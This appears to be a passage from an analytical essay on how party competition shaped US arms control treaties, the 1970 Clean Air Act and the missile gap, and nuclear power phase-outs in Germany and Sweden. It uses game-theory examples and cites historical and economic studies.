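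If all 100 senators voted, Barack Obama needed nine Republican votes to get New START through the Senate. Republicans looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had helped defeat the test ban in 1999. Administration officials contacted Kyl at least thirty times. In May 2010 Obama promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex, which he said was more than he would have chosen to spend. Republicans gained six Senate seats that November, and Kyl then announced that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year. "The price for New START just went up," a Senate staff member told Arms Control Today. Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion, and wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit missile defense.

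Kyl still voted against the treaty, but the administration kept the offer open and won the support of Bob Corker of Tennessee and senior officials from earlier Republican administrations. The Senate approved the treaty 71–26, its smallest majority for any arms control treaty it has approved.

The Senate wrote the bargain into its resolution of consent, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010). Obama had to certify that he intended both to modernize or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines that carry nuclear weapons and to speed up the design of two plants for handling plutonium and uranium. If Congress provided less money than planned, the president had sixty days to report how to make up the shortfall and whether the United States should remain in the treaty.

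These conditions mostly required the president to state intentions and write reports. The administration postponed the plutonium building in 2012 and later cancelled it, though the larger program went ahead. A potential supporter who worries about being cheated after the vote therefore has some reason to ask for more at the start. The president has to worry that someone will negotiate the terms and then withhold support, as Kyl did with the treaty.

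Whether all this is a drawback depends on one's view of the weapons. In *Restoring Nuclear Bipartisanship*, Maurer (2021) argues that modernization and arms control help each other. Both take decades and are easy to attack when budgets are tight or tempers are short, so linking them gives each more defenders. He also thinks rivals bargain seriously only when they feel threatened, and points out that the United States deployed new medium-range missiles in Europe before it got the INF Treaty. Maurer admits that Soviet sources are too scarce to show that the missiles were decisive. People who want fewer weapons overall will find his argument less persuasive, because it implies that every treaty requires a buildup first.

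### The treaty nobody could buy

In 1999 the Republican Senate soundly rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that President Clinton had backed, even though the treaty was popular and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported it. Two years earlier, Clinton had persuaded much the same Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bower (2008) compares the two fights in *An Invitation to Struggle*.

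Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed both treaties and could keep them off the Senate floor. In return for releasing the Chemical Weapons Convention, he demanded, among other things, reform of the United Nations and a reorganization of the State Department. He was not asking for weapons, which suggests that the model better describes what it takes to win a senator's endorsement than what it takes to get past a senator who can block a treaty. Helms voted against the convention even after the concessions. Its main advocate was Richard Lugar, a Republican whom undecided senators respected, and in the last days Robert Dole and the majority leader, Trent Lott, also came to support it. The chemical industry lobbied for it because staying out would have hurt the industry's trade. American law already required the military to destroy its chemical weapons,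 so the country gave up very little by joining.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had none of these advantages. From the spring of 1999 Kyl quietly gathered votes against it. Byron Dorgan, a Democrat who had not noticed, threatened to stay on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" until Republicans scheduled a vote. In late September Lott suddenly offered one, with only ten hours of debate. The Democrats had been demanding a vote so loudly that they could hardly refuse. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), all the Democrats and seven Republicans supported the treaty at that point, and Clinton needed fifteen more votes. The press had just reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance.

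Then Lugar announced his opposition. One critic's text in the Congressional Record (1999) called this the "kiss-of-death" for the treaty, which it probably was. *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (USIS Washington File, 1999) reported that leaders of both parties tried to postpone the vote, but the talks collapsed on the final day. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

Bower blames partisanship and weak leadership by Clinton, who had done little for the treaty since signing it in 1996 and had recently been through an impeachment trial. Both surely mattered, but Clinton also had less to offer in return for support than Kennedy did. In 1963 Kennedy could offer the military more underground tests because his treaty allowed them. Clinton's treaty permanently banned all tests, so his own package of safeguards could offer only laboratories and computer simulations as a substitute,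 and the laboratory directors themselves were lukewarm.

Many opponents still supported the American moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and set off no nuclear explosions for more than three decades. Because the moratorium was not binding, a president could end it at any time. In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing again.

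### Nunn, Lugar and the loose warheads

Nunn and Lugar had earlier shown that Congress could reduce nuclear danger without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, with nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads on its territory. Nunn and the Democratic representative Les Aspin proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defense budget on aid and on securing the weapons. They dropped the plan because members of Congress feared that voters would see it as foreign aid during a recession. Nunn then recruited Lugar, and they cut the sum to $400 million and concentrated on the weapons. Within weeks the Senate passed the new plan 86–8. President Bush, who had shown little enthusiasm, signed it in December.

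The Nunn-Lugar program helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, and it paid for deactivating more than 7,500 warheads in all. It did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and put no limits on American forces, so hawks had little reason to demand concessions in return for their support. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, wrote the legislation and were also the two people best placed to endorse it.

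The Nunn-Lugar program was well targeted, since it dealt directly with warheads that someone might steal or sell. But it created no permanent obligation. Congress had to fund it each year, and Russia had to give Americans access to its sites. Russia allowed the main agreement to lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation soon afterwards.

### Leaving is easier than joining

Polarization gives Democratic presidents a reason to avoid the Senate, as Kreps and colleagues predicted. Obama did so with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its uranium program in return for relief from sanctions. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. Because the deal was not a treaty, its opponents had to pass a resolution against it, and 42 senators, all Democrats or their independent allies, blocked the resolution with a filibuster. No Republican supported the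 deal. Trump abandoned it in May 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond its limits.

Republican support might not have saved the deal. The INF Treaty had that support when the Senate approved it with 93 votes in 1988, but Trump withdrew from it in August 2019. George W. Bush had left the ABM Treaty in 2002, though only two senators had opposed it thirty years earlier. The Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. In practice, presidents have withdrawn on their own authority, usually needing only to give notice. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan.

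Still, the INF Treaty lasted 31 years and the ABM Treaty 30. A large bipartisan majority may make withdrawal more embarrassing, or it may only reflect that a treaty suits the country's interests at the time. The United States left the INF Treaty because Russia had been testing a prohibited missile since 2008, and left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defenses against countries such as North Korea.

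Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START in 2021 for five years, the most its terms allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and inspections, which had stopped in the pandemic, never resumed. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year. Trump, who considered the treaty a bad deal, called for a new and better one instead of an extension. It expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no binding limit on their long-range forces. They had also been without binding limits after SALT I's limits on missiles lapsed in 1977, and for years afterwards both countries mostly observed limits that they had no legal duty to keep.

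The American nuclear modernization program that helped win Senate votes for New START in 2010 has continued, and its submarines and bombers should be in service for decades after the treaty's expiration.

### If arms control itself was the mistake

Some critics think the parties hardly matter, because the treaties could not have worked anyway. *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), a symposium published by the National Institute for Public Policy, makes this case from the hawkish side. In it, Michaela Dodge cites the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", because hostile countries will not accept limits that matter and friendly ones don't need them. Dodge adds that democracies are reluctant to punish cheating, because admitting it may mean losing the treaty. Christopher Ford, a former official who does not count himself a die-hard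 sceptic, notes that the United States took until 2014 to publicly accuse Russia over the missile it had begun testing in 2008.

At the same event, Susan Koch described a study of four violations, by interwar Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended well. After years of American pressure, Moscow admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty and dismantled enough of the radar to make it useless. The study covered only violations, so it cannot show how often countries comply. Koch anticipated this objection and answered that agreements that nobody has violated are rare.

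Some evidence supports the sceptics. Miller, who favored arms control, found that the American stock of deployed warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, the decade of the SALT talks, while the Soviet stock tripled. He also noted that several treaties banned weapons from places that had none, such as Antarctica and the seabed. Cross-party agreement in the Senate could not make those treaties more ambitious or make the Soviet Union comply.

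But Gray's rule is too simple. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still rivals, and both kept to the agreement. Each benefited from less fallout and could detect the other's tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though, as Miller says, the most worrying countries stayed outside it or tried to evade it. The sceptics are more convincing about treaties that require a rival to give up a weapon it badly wants.

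Ford also observes that American experts in both parties now largely agree about nuclear weapons, perhaps for the first time in his life, and that they think the country needs more of them to deter Russia and China at once. A new treaty would have to overcome that agreement as well as the Senate's rules. If Trump signed one after January 2027 and all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported it, he would still need eleven Republicans. He would probably have to concede less to win them than a Democratic president would.

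## When parties compete to look stricter or bolder

When a cause is so popular that resisting it is politically dangerous, two rivals may each try to look more committed than the other, and they can end up with a stricter law than either wanted. By contrast, a senator who held back his vote on an arms treaty could often get something for it, because few voters were likely to punish him for waiting.

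Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian described this trap in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) and called it the "politicians' dilemma". Their example was the Clean Air Act of 1970, still the basis of American air pollution law. They argued that competition between President Nixon and Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, made the Act stricter than either man would have preferred.

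### The politicians' dilemma as a game

Suppose two politicians, A and B, expect to run against each other, and voters are angry about smog. Each can back a mild bill or a strict one, and both privately think the strict one goes too far. The strict bill passes if either of them backs it, because few legislators dare to vote against it. A mild law is worth 3 points to each politician and a strict law is worth 2. If only one backs the strict bill, he also gains 2 points in votes and his rival loses 2. In the table, A's points come first.

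| | B backs the mild bill | B backs the strict bill |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the mild bill | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A backs the strict bill | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better with the strict bill, scoring 4 points instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both choose the strict bill and get 2 points each, though both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people who each act sensibly and both end up worse off.

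The politician who moves first must value the votes (2 points) more than he dislikes the strict law (1 point). A reluctant rival then needs much less reason to follow, because the strict law is coming anyway and holding out would only lose him votes.

If the reluctant one is president, he can also veto the bill. If a veto leaves mild rules in place, he keeps his 3 points for policy but loses 2 in votes, for a total of 1, while signing gives him 2. With these numbers he signs, but he would veto if he disliked the law more than he valued the votes.

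Downs's politicians care only about winning, so they would never face this dilemma, and they would stop at the median voter's position. But real voters seldom read bills, and if they notice only which candidate sounds tougher, candidates can keep outdoing each other until their positions are tougher than most voters would choose.

### How the bids rose in 1970

Neither Muskie nor Nixon started out as an environmentalist. Lyndon Johnson, as Senate majority leader, had put Muskie on the Public Works Committee as a punishment, and Muskie reportedly asked why he should care about air coming from Maine. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said Nixon thought the environmental movement "reflected weaknesses of the American character", according to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016).

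The environment was hardly an issue in the 1968 election. An oil spill off Santa Barbara in 1969 made it one, and in April 1970 about 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day. By then Muskie, known in the Senate as "Mr. Clean", was the likely Democratic candidate for 1972. Daniels, Follett and Davis trace what happened next in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, using White House memos and the committee's private transcripts.

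| Date | Step | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | Muskie's first bill | Widened the rules on vehicles, but still asked whether controls were technically feasible |
| February 1970 | Nixon's message to Congress | Called for national air quality standards; his administration's target date for cleaner cars was 1980 |
| March 1970 | Muskie's second bill | Set out to rewrite the whole of the existing law |
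| June 1970 | House bill | Adopted most of Nixon's proposals; members narrowly rejected a 1975 deadline for cars |
| September 1970 | Senate bill | Based standards on health alone, required a 90 percent cut in car pollution by 1975, and added criminal penalties and lawsuits by citizens |
| December 1970 | Final law | Kept the Senate's deadline, with a single one-year extension, and strengthened federal power over state plans |

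President Nixon, a Republican, at first went further than Muskie in an important respect, because he proposed national standards. Muskie had wanted standards to vary by region, and in 1968 he had warned against "the straitjacket of Federal standards". He feared that a national standard would be only as strict as the most permissive state would accept. After Nixon's message, Muskie came to support national standards and then made them much tougher.

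Vogel, in *A Big Agenda*, called the contest a "bidding war", but Nixon joined it reluctantly. He told his adviser John Whitaker, "Don't try to 'out-clean' Mr. Muskie; there's no way you can do it." He wanted a position between those of Muskie's committee and the more conservative House committee. In the game, he is the politician who follows because holding out would lose him votes.

The Senate passed its bill unanimously, and only one member of the House had voted against the House's weaker version. Whitaker wrote that the administration could not openly oppose the Senate bill without looking "too soft on pollution". Instead, the administration worked quietly through the House members of the conference committee.

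The timing of the conference talks is the best evidence that fear of voters drove the bids. In October, a White House aide predicted that waiting until after the November midterm elections would give the administration "a little more freedom to maneuver". The House members accepted the 1975 deadline just before the elections, but afterward nobody could clearly remember agreeing to it.

The House side then offered to keep the deadline but allow unlimited extensions. Some senators were ready to settle for one more year. Muskie told them in private that he would rather let the bill die, all eight backed him, and the House gave in. Most of this account comes from Leon Billings, Muskie's loyal staff director, and may flatter Muskie. If it is roughly right, the dilemma describes Nixon better than Muskie, who had come to want the strict law or at least had promised it too publicly to retreat.

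Nixon considered a veto because of the car standards. His aides persuaded him to sign and seek amendments later, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020). He signed on the last day of the year and did not invite Muskie.

Competition between the two leaders made the bill very hard to stop, but it explains less about what the law contained. Muskie's subcommittee wrote it fairly cooperatively behind closed doors, where members had no audience to impress. Thomas Eagleton, a Democrat from Missouri, insisted on fixed deadlines. Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican who did not want Muskie to become president, pushed hardest for standards that would force companies to invent cleaner technology. The idea of letting citizens sue came from a law professor in Michigan.

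Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* describes another explanation for the law's strictness, from Elliott and his co-authors. Environmental groups were still too new to have much standing in Washington, so none could assure the public that a milder law would be good enough. Presidents seeking support for an arms treaty could at least look for a respected hawk to endorse it.

### Missed deadlines and cleaner air

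The Act does well on the tests of strong governance. Billings and his Republican counterpart, Thomas Jorling, replaced "may" with "shall" wherever they could, so the EPA had duties where earlier laws had given officials a choice. Citizens could sue the agency if it failed to carry out those duties.

They had good reason to be suspicious. A politician gets credit for announcing a strict law, while weak enforcement attracts much less notice. *A Voting Model of Environmental Legislation* (Ruzicska, 2020), a master's thesis, uses an election model to study why governments might pass environmental standards that are too strict and then fail to enforce them. Four months after the signing, Nixon told car executives in his office that his views were "extremely pro-business" and that his administration was fighting a delaying action in many cases. Ruckelshaus, whom Nixon had appointed, nevertheless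 announced that he was going after polluters and began doing so.

The carmakers missed the 1975 deadline. The EPA granted the extra year, and Congress then postponed the standards twice and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides. New cars reached the 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide only in the early 1980s, about when Nixon's original target would have required it. The strict deadline may still have helped, because a 1980 deadline would probably have slipped too. Eagleton had told the committee that Congress might well amend the dates within a few years, but that without any date the work would drag on into the 1990s.

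The industry's warnings proved less realistic than the deadline. In 1972 a vice president of General Motors told Congress that fitting catalytic converters to all its 1975 models could conceivably halt the company's entire production, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. Production continued in 1975, when most new American cars had converters.

National emissions of the six most common air pollutants fell by more than three quarters between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew several times larger. The law promised healthy air for everyone, but *The Political Economy of Environmental Regulation*, a textbook chapter, notes that tens of millions of Americans still sometimes breathe dangerous levels of smog.

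### Other explanations for the Act

Perhaps voters were so worried about pollution that any president and Congress would have passed a strict law. In a May 1971 White House poll, 79 percent of people called air and water pollution a very important problem, and 77 percent favored closing factories that kept breaking pollution laws.

Public concern does not automatically become law, and Schattschneider's point about attentive industries suggests that the carmakers should have won. Schroeder answers that companies can offer politicians money, but ordinary people can offer votes. Anyone who is already going to the polls can choose the candidate who is tougher on pollution without joining or organizing anything. Membership of the main conservation groups had passed a million by 1972. If four times as many people were willing to vote on the issue, which is only a guess, they would have made up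 5 to 7 percent of the electorate. Schroeder thinks self-interest could explain their votes, since people wanted to protect their own health. Other scholars see the laws of those years as a rare moment when citizens put the common good first.

The water pollution law of 1972 offers a rough test of how much the rivalry mattered. By that October Muskie had dropped out of the presidential race, and Nixon was far ahead of the Democratic nominee. Nixon vetoed the water bill, and Congress overrode him the next day. The comparison isn't perfect, because the bill was expensive and Nixon gave that as his reason. But it suggests that Muskie's candidacy had a good deal to do with Nixon's signature in 1970, and that Congress might have passed a strong law anyway.

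The auto industry's wish for a single national standard explains the earlier laws better than the 1970 law. Carmakers did not want to build different cars for different states, and in 1967 Congress preempted state emission standards for new cars everywhere except California. By 1970 carmakers already had most of what they wanted from Washington, and they fought the new law's 1975 deadline.

Other scholars point to competition between states. Ruckelshaus remembered Governor George Wallace of Alabama advertising in Indiana newspapers for factories to move south, where they could pour waste into the river. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that older industrial states, which were already moving toward regulation, gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. Robert Crandall, writing for the Cato Institute,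 found that votes for strict controls came mostly from the slow-growing industrial states of the Midwest and Northeast. This explanation is persuasive for the clean air fights later in the 1970s, when Congress divided by region, but it can't explain why senators from the South and West also voted for the 1970 bill.

### The missile gap

A decade earlier, the same kind of rivalry had helped produce more of a dangerous technology. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and that October it launched the Sputnik satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind.

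Intelligence estimates seemed to confirm the missile gap. In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1960, while the Air Force put the figure at 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By early 1960 the CIA had lowered its forecast to 36 by the end of that year, but the Soviet Union deployed only two.

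Democrats attacked President Eisenhower for letting this supposed missile gap develop. According to the historian Julian Zelizer, they accused Republican leaders of sacrificing national security for lower taxes and balanced budgets, and built an image of their own party as hawkish. John Kennedy made the charge part of his 1960 presidential campaign.

The claim of a missile gap was very hard to refute. As Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*, American U-2 spy planes could not photograph the whole Soviet Union, and Air Force officers insisted that the missiles not yet found might be in the areas not photographed. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he could not publish his evidence without revealing how he had obtained it.

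Eisenhower also had less reason to join the bidding, because the Constitution barred him from a third term. He sped up the missile program after Sputnik but resisted the much larger military budgets his critics demanded. His vice president, Richard Nixon, was running to succeed him and had more to lose. In July 1960 Nixon reached an agreement with Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, that called for higher defense spending, which infuriated Eisenhower. The game predicts this difference, since a politician who will not face the voters again has few votes to gain by outbidding anyone.

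Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, or that any gap favored the United States. Kennedy said it was too early to judge. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, calls that answer a lie, because CIA briefers had told Kennedy the truth during the campaign and Eisenhower had repeated it the day before the inauguration. Others have said that Kennedy lacked the intelligence during the campaign. That could excuse his 1960 speeches, but hardly his answer in February 1961.

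Satellite photographs settled the question later in 1961, but the build-up went on. Kennedy had already ordered more missile submarines and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The political contest was only part of the reason, since the armed services wanted large forces anyway and Eisenhower had planned for hundreds of Minutemen. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* says that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but it is fair. Politicians campaigned on the frightening numbers and kept doing so as the CIA reduced them.

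### What decides which way the bidding goes

Politicians offer to restrict a technology when voters fear it more than they fear going without it or falling behind a rival. Americans in 1960 were terrified of Soviet nuclear missiles, but the obvious answer seemed to be more American ones, so the country built more. In 1970, smog came from American cars and factories, so the answer was to control them. People who oppose AI rules now warn about falling behind China.

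What voters fear most can change quickly. Within three years of the Clean Air Act, the Arab oil embargo had drivers waiting in line for gasoline. The air was not much cleaner than before, but voters now had fuel shortages to worry about. Many states gave up their ambitious plans to cut emissions, and the White House tried to weaken the Act.

The outcome also depends on who can check what the politicians and their allies claim. Anyone could see smog, and engineers could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe. While carmakers were telling the Senate committee that its standards were impossible, a General Motors technician met Jorling in the men's room and told him, "We can build whatever you tell us to build." Others anonymously sent the committee internal company documents. In the missile debate, nearly all the evidence was secret, and the officers who interpreted it wanted more missiles.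 When outsiders cannot check the claims, whoever describes the more alarming danger has the advantage, and that could lead to an unnecessary ban as easily as an unnecessary weapon.

Checking the claims also does more good if it happens early. Congress postponed a deadline that proved too strict, but the missiles Kennedy ordered were much harder to give up, even after everyone knew the gap had never existed.

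Finally, bidding depends on whether voters already think one party handles the issue better, which political scientists call issue ownership. Neither party owned the environment in 1970, so Nixon could hope for some credit. If voters had firmly trusted the Democrats on pollution, signing the strict bill might have won him back only half a point of the 2 he stood to lose. A veto would have been worth 1 point, so he would have blocked the bill. The parties would then have ended up in the kind of obstruction that Lee describes instead of outbidding each other.

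A party can still challenge its rival's ownership of an issue if the issue is important enough. Kennedy did so on defense when the Republican president, Eisenhower, was a former five-star general. In 1988 George H. W. Bush attacked his Democratic opponent over the filthy water in Boston Harbor, and as president he proposed and signed the 1990 amendments that strengthened the Clean Air Act. Robert Hahn, writing for the Cato Institute that year, described politicians around the world racing to be the most "green". A party may also try to claim a newer issue before its rival does, as Hickenlooper wants Democrats to do with AI safety.

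## Nuclear power as a party issue in Germany, Sweden and the United States

In West Germany, a new party took up the opposition to nuclear power. During the 1970s the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats all wanted more reactors, so opponents had nobody to vote for and protested at the building sites. In 1975 they began a months-long occupation of the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the utility eventually abandoned the project. Activists from these campaigns helped found the Greens in 1980. Germany distributes seats in the national parliament, the Bundestag, in proportion to votes among parties that win at least 5 percent, and the Greens entered it in 1983 with 5.6 percent.

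Three years later the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread fallout over much of West Germany. The Social Democrats, who were in opposition and losing young voters to the Greens, resolved that summer to give up nuclear power within ten years.

### Germany's two exits

In 1998 Germany's Social Democrats won 298 of the 669 seats in the Bundestag and formed a coalition with the Greens, who had 47. An end to nuclear power was one of the Greens' main conditions. The new government negotiated the terms with the utilities, and the deal they reached in 2000 became law in 2002. Each reactor could produce a fixed amount of electricity, based on a total operating life of about 32 years, and then had to close. Owners could transfer allowances from old plants to newer ones. The law banned new reactors, and the last existing one would have closed in about 2022.

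The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats opposed the phase-out law. Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in 2005, but she governed with the Social Democrats, who had backed the law and insisted on keeping it. After the 2009 election she replaced them with the Free Democrats, and in 2010 the new coalition extended the reactors' lives by eight to fourteen years.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest German reactors offline. About 250,000 people joined protests across Germany, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). On March 27 Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a rich southwestern state it had led since 1953, and a Green then became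 head of a state government for the first time.

Merkel asked the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply to advise her on the ethics of nuclear power. Its seventeen members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the chairman of the chemical company BASF and former politicians from the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats. After eight weeks they recommended that Germany leave nuclear power within a decade. The commission's report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), explains that the members still disagreed about how to judge the risk but agreed on what to do.

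On June 30 the Bundestag approved a second phase-out by 513 votes to 79. Most of the votes against it came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. The new law gave every reactor a closing date, the last of them at the end of 2022.

Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her mind because the accident happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. Her critics thought she was trying to save votes. The timing gave their view some support, since she suspended the extension less than two weeks before the Baden-Württemberg election. Bellona (2011), an environmental group, also reported that her earlier support for nuclear power had hurt her popularity. Whatever her motive, her party could no longer campaign against the phase-out after voting for it.

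In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government owed nuclear plant owners compensation for some of their losses from the change of course, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The owners had accepted the first phase-out without compensation.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put pressure on Germany's nuclear phase-out because the country had relied on Russian gas. The Free Democrats, then governing with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to keep the last three reactors running. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let the reactors run for three and a half more months, and they closed on April 15, 2023.

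The parties have since moved apart again. In March 2026 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) proposed restarting nuclear power, according to *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), a report by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democratic chancellor, has called the exit a serious mistake, but he governs with the Social Democrats, who oppose a return, as do the Greens and the Left Party. The other parties also refuse to work with the AfD, so the Christian Democrats and the AfD, the two largest parties in the Bundestag, cannot easily combine their votes. Former plant managers told the government in a letter that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). A restart becomes less feasible each year because the owners are dismantling the plants. In October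 2025 they blew up both cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

Germany's 2011 phase-out law is an example of very strong governance, because it was binding, the government enforced it on every reactor, and it has outlasted several coalitions. It also addressed the risk of accidents well, since a reactor without fuel cannot melt down, but it did nothing about existing waste or the French reactors across the border.

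### What replaced the reactors

Germany's nuclear phase-out was a strong rule, but it may have done more harm than good. Jarvis and colleagues estimated the effect of closing ten of the country's seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. They used hourly data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to train a machine learning model to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They then ran the model with and without the closures and took the difference as their estimate.

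The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2 and gas plants 8.3. Most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal.

To estimate deaths, the researchers used published figures on the health damage from about 400 of Europe's largest coal plants. They concluded that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They estimated the annual costs, in 2017 dollars, as follows; the items do not add up exactly because of rounding.

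| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | $1.8 billion |
| More expensive electricity production | $1.6 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | –$0.2 billion |
| Total | $12.2 billion |

The total depends heavily on the deaths, which the researchers valued at $7.9 million each. Using an official value of $3 million roughly halves the total. When they instead used readings from pollution monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometers of a fossil fuel plant, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion. Allowing for the possibility that the phase-out had encouraged more wind and solar power reduced the total to $10.4 billion. The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes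 and Jha), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

Other estimates differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, fewer than Jarvis's annual figure implies by the end of 2017 alone. The campaign group WePlanet estimated 19,200, but assumed that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost electricity. In the Jarvis study, gas and imports replaced about a third. The exact toll is uncertain, but all three estimates are in the thousands.

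Jarvis and colleagues considered whether the lower risk of an accident could justify the cost of Germany's phase-out. They compared the approximate cost of the phase-out over 21 years, $250 billion, with a high estimate of the cost of Fukushima, $750 billion. On these figures, the phase-out would break even only if Germany had otherwise faced a one in three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in that time. At the bottom of the published range for the phase-out's cost, the same calculation gives about one in ten.

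The actual chance was probably far lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette of a 50 percent chance of an accident at least that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so even the 60-year figure implies roughly a 1 percent chance of one there in 21 years. An earlier version of that work, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), warned that the fixation on nuclear risk after Fukushima might hide the much larger death toll from air pollution.

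Critics of nuclear power give its risks more weight. Wealer, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *High-Priced and Dangerous*, a report from the German Institute for Economic Research, argue that nuclear power has never been profitable, that its waste will endanger people for over a million years, and that it helps spread nuclear weapons. Präger, Breyer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Nuclear Power's Suitability for Climate Change Mitigation*, object mainly to the unresolved risk of accidents. Some members of the Ethics Commission went further and rejected judging risk by multiplying a disaster's damage by its probability. In their view, nobody may impose the risk of a disaster with no clear limits in space or time, however unlikely it is.

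These are serious arguments against building reactors, but weaker arguments for closing ones that already run. The owners had already paid for construction, and Germany needs a permanent store for its waste whether the reactors run for thirty years or forty. The refusal to weigh probabilities is harder to answer, because it is a moral position and not an estimate. But the Commission as a whole said that reactors should run only until "a less risky energy supply" could replace them. By that standard, Germany should have closed coal plants first. It did not pass a law to end coal power until 2020, and that law allows some plants to run until 2038.

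German parties did little to draw attention to this. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Jarvis said the debate had mostly concerned electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best". Nobody can trace a death from lung disease to a particular coal plant, so no party had identifiable victims to speak for. The four companies that owned the reactors might have raised the issue, but they also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors closed. In a 2015 survey more than 81 percent of Germans still supported the phase-out.

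### A referendum without a yes

In Sweden, the Centre Party, which began as a farmers' party and had been in parliament for decades, campaigned against nuclear power in 1976. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister, ending four decades of Social Democratic government. His coalition partners wanted more reactors, and he resigned over the dispute in 1978.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Sweden's Social Democrats agreed to a referendum on nuclear power. The parties wrote three options for the vote, which was held in March 1980.

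| Option | Main supporters | What it promised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Finish and use twelve reactors, then phase them out | 18.9% |
| 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with energy saving and public ownership of large power plants | 39.1% |
| 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Build no more reactors and close the existing six within ten years | 38.7% |

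The remaining 3.3 percent of ballots were blank. No option allowed a voter to keep nuclear power permanently, although the Moderates and much of Swedish industry wanted that. The ballot is a strong example of what Schattschneider described as the power to define the alternatives. The first two options were nearly identical on reactors, and the Social Democrats added public ownership to theirs largely to avoid campaigning alongside the Moderates.

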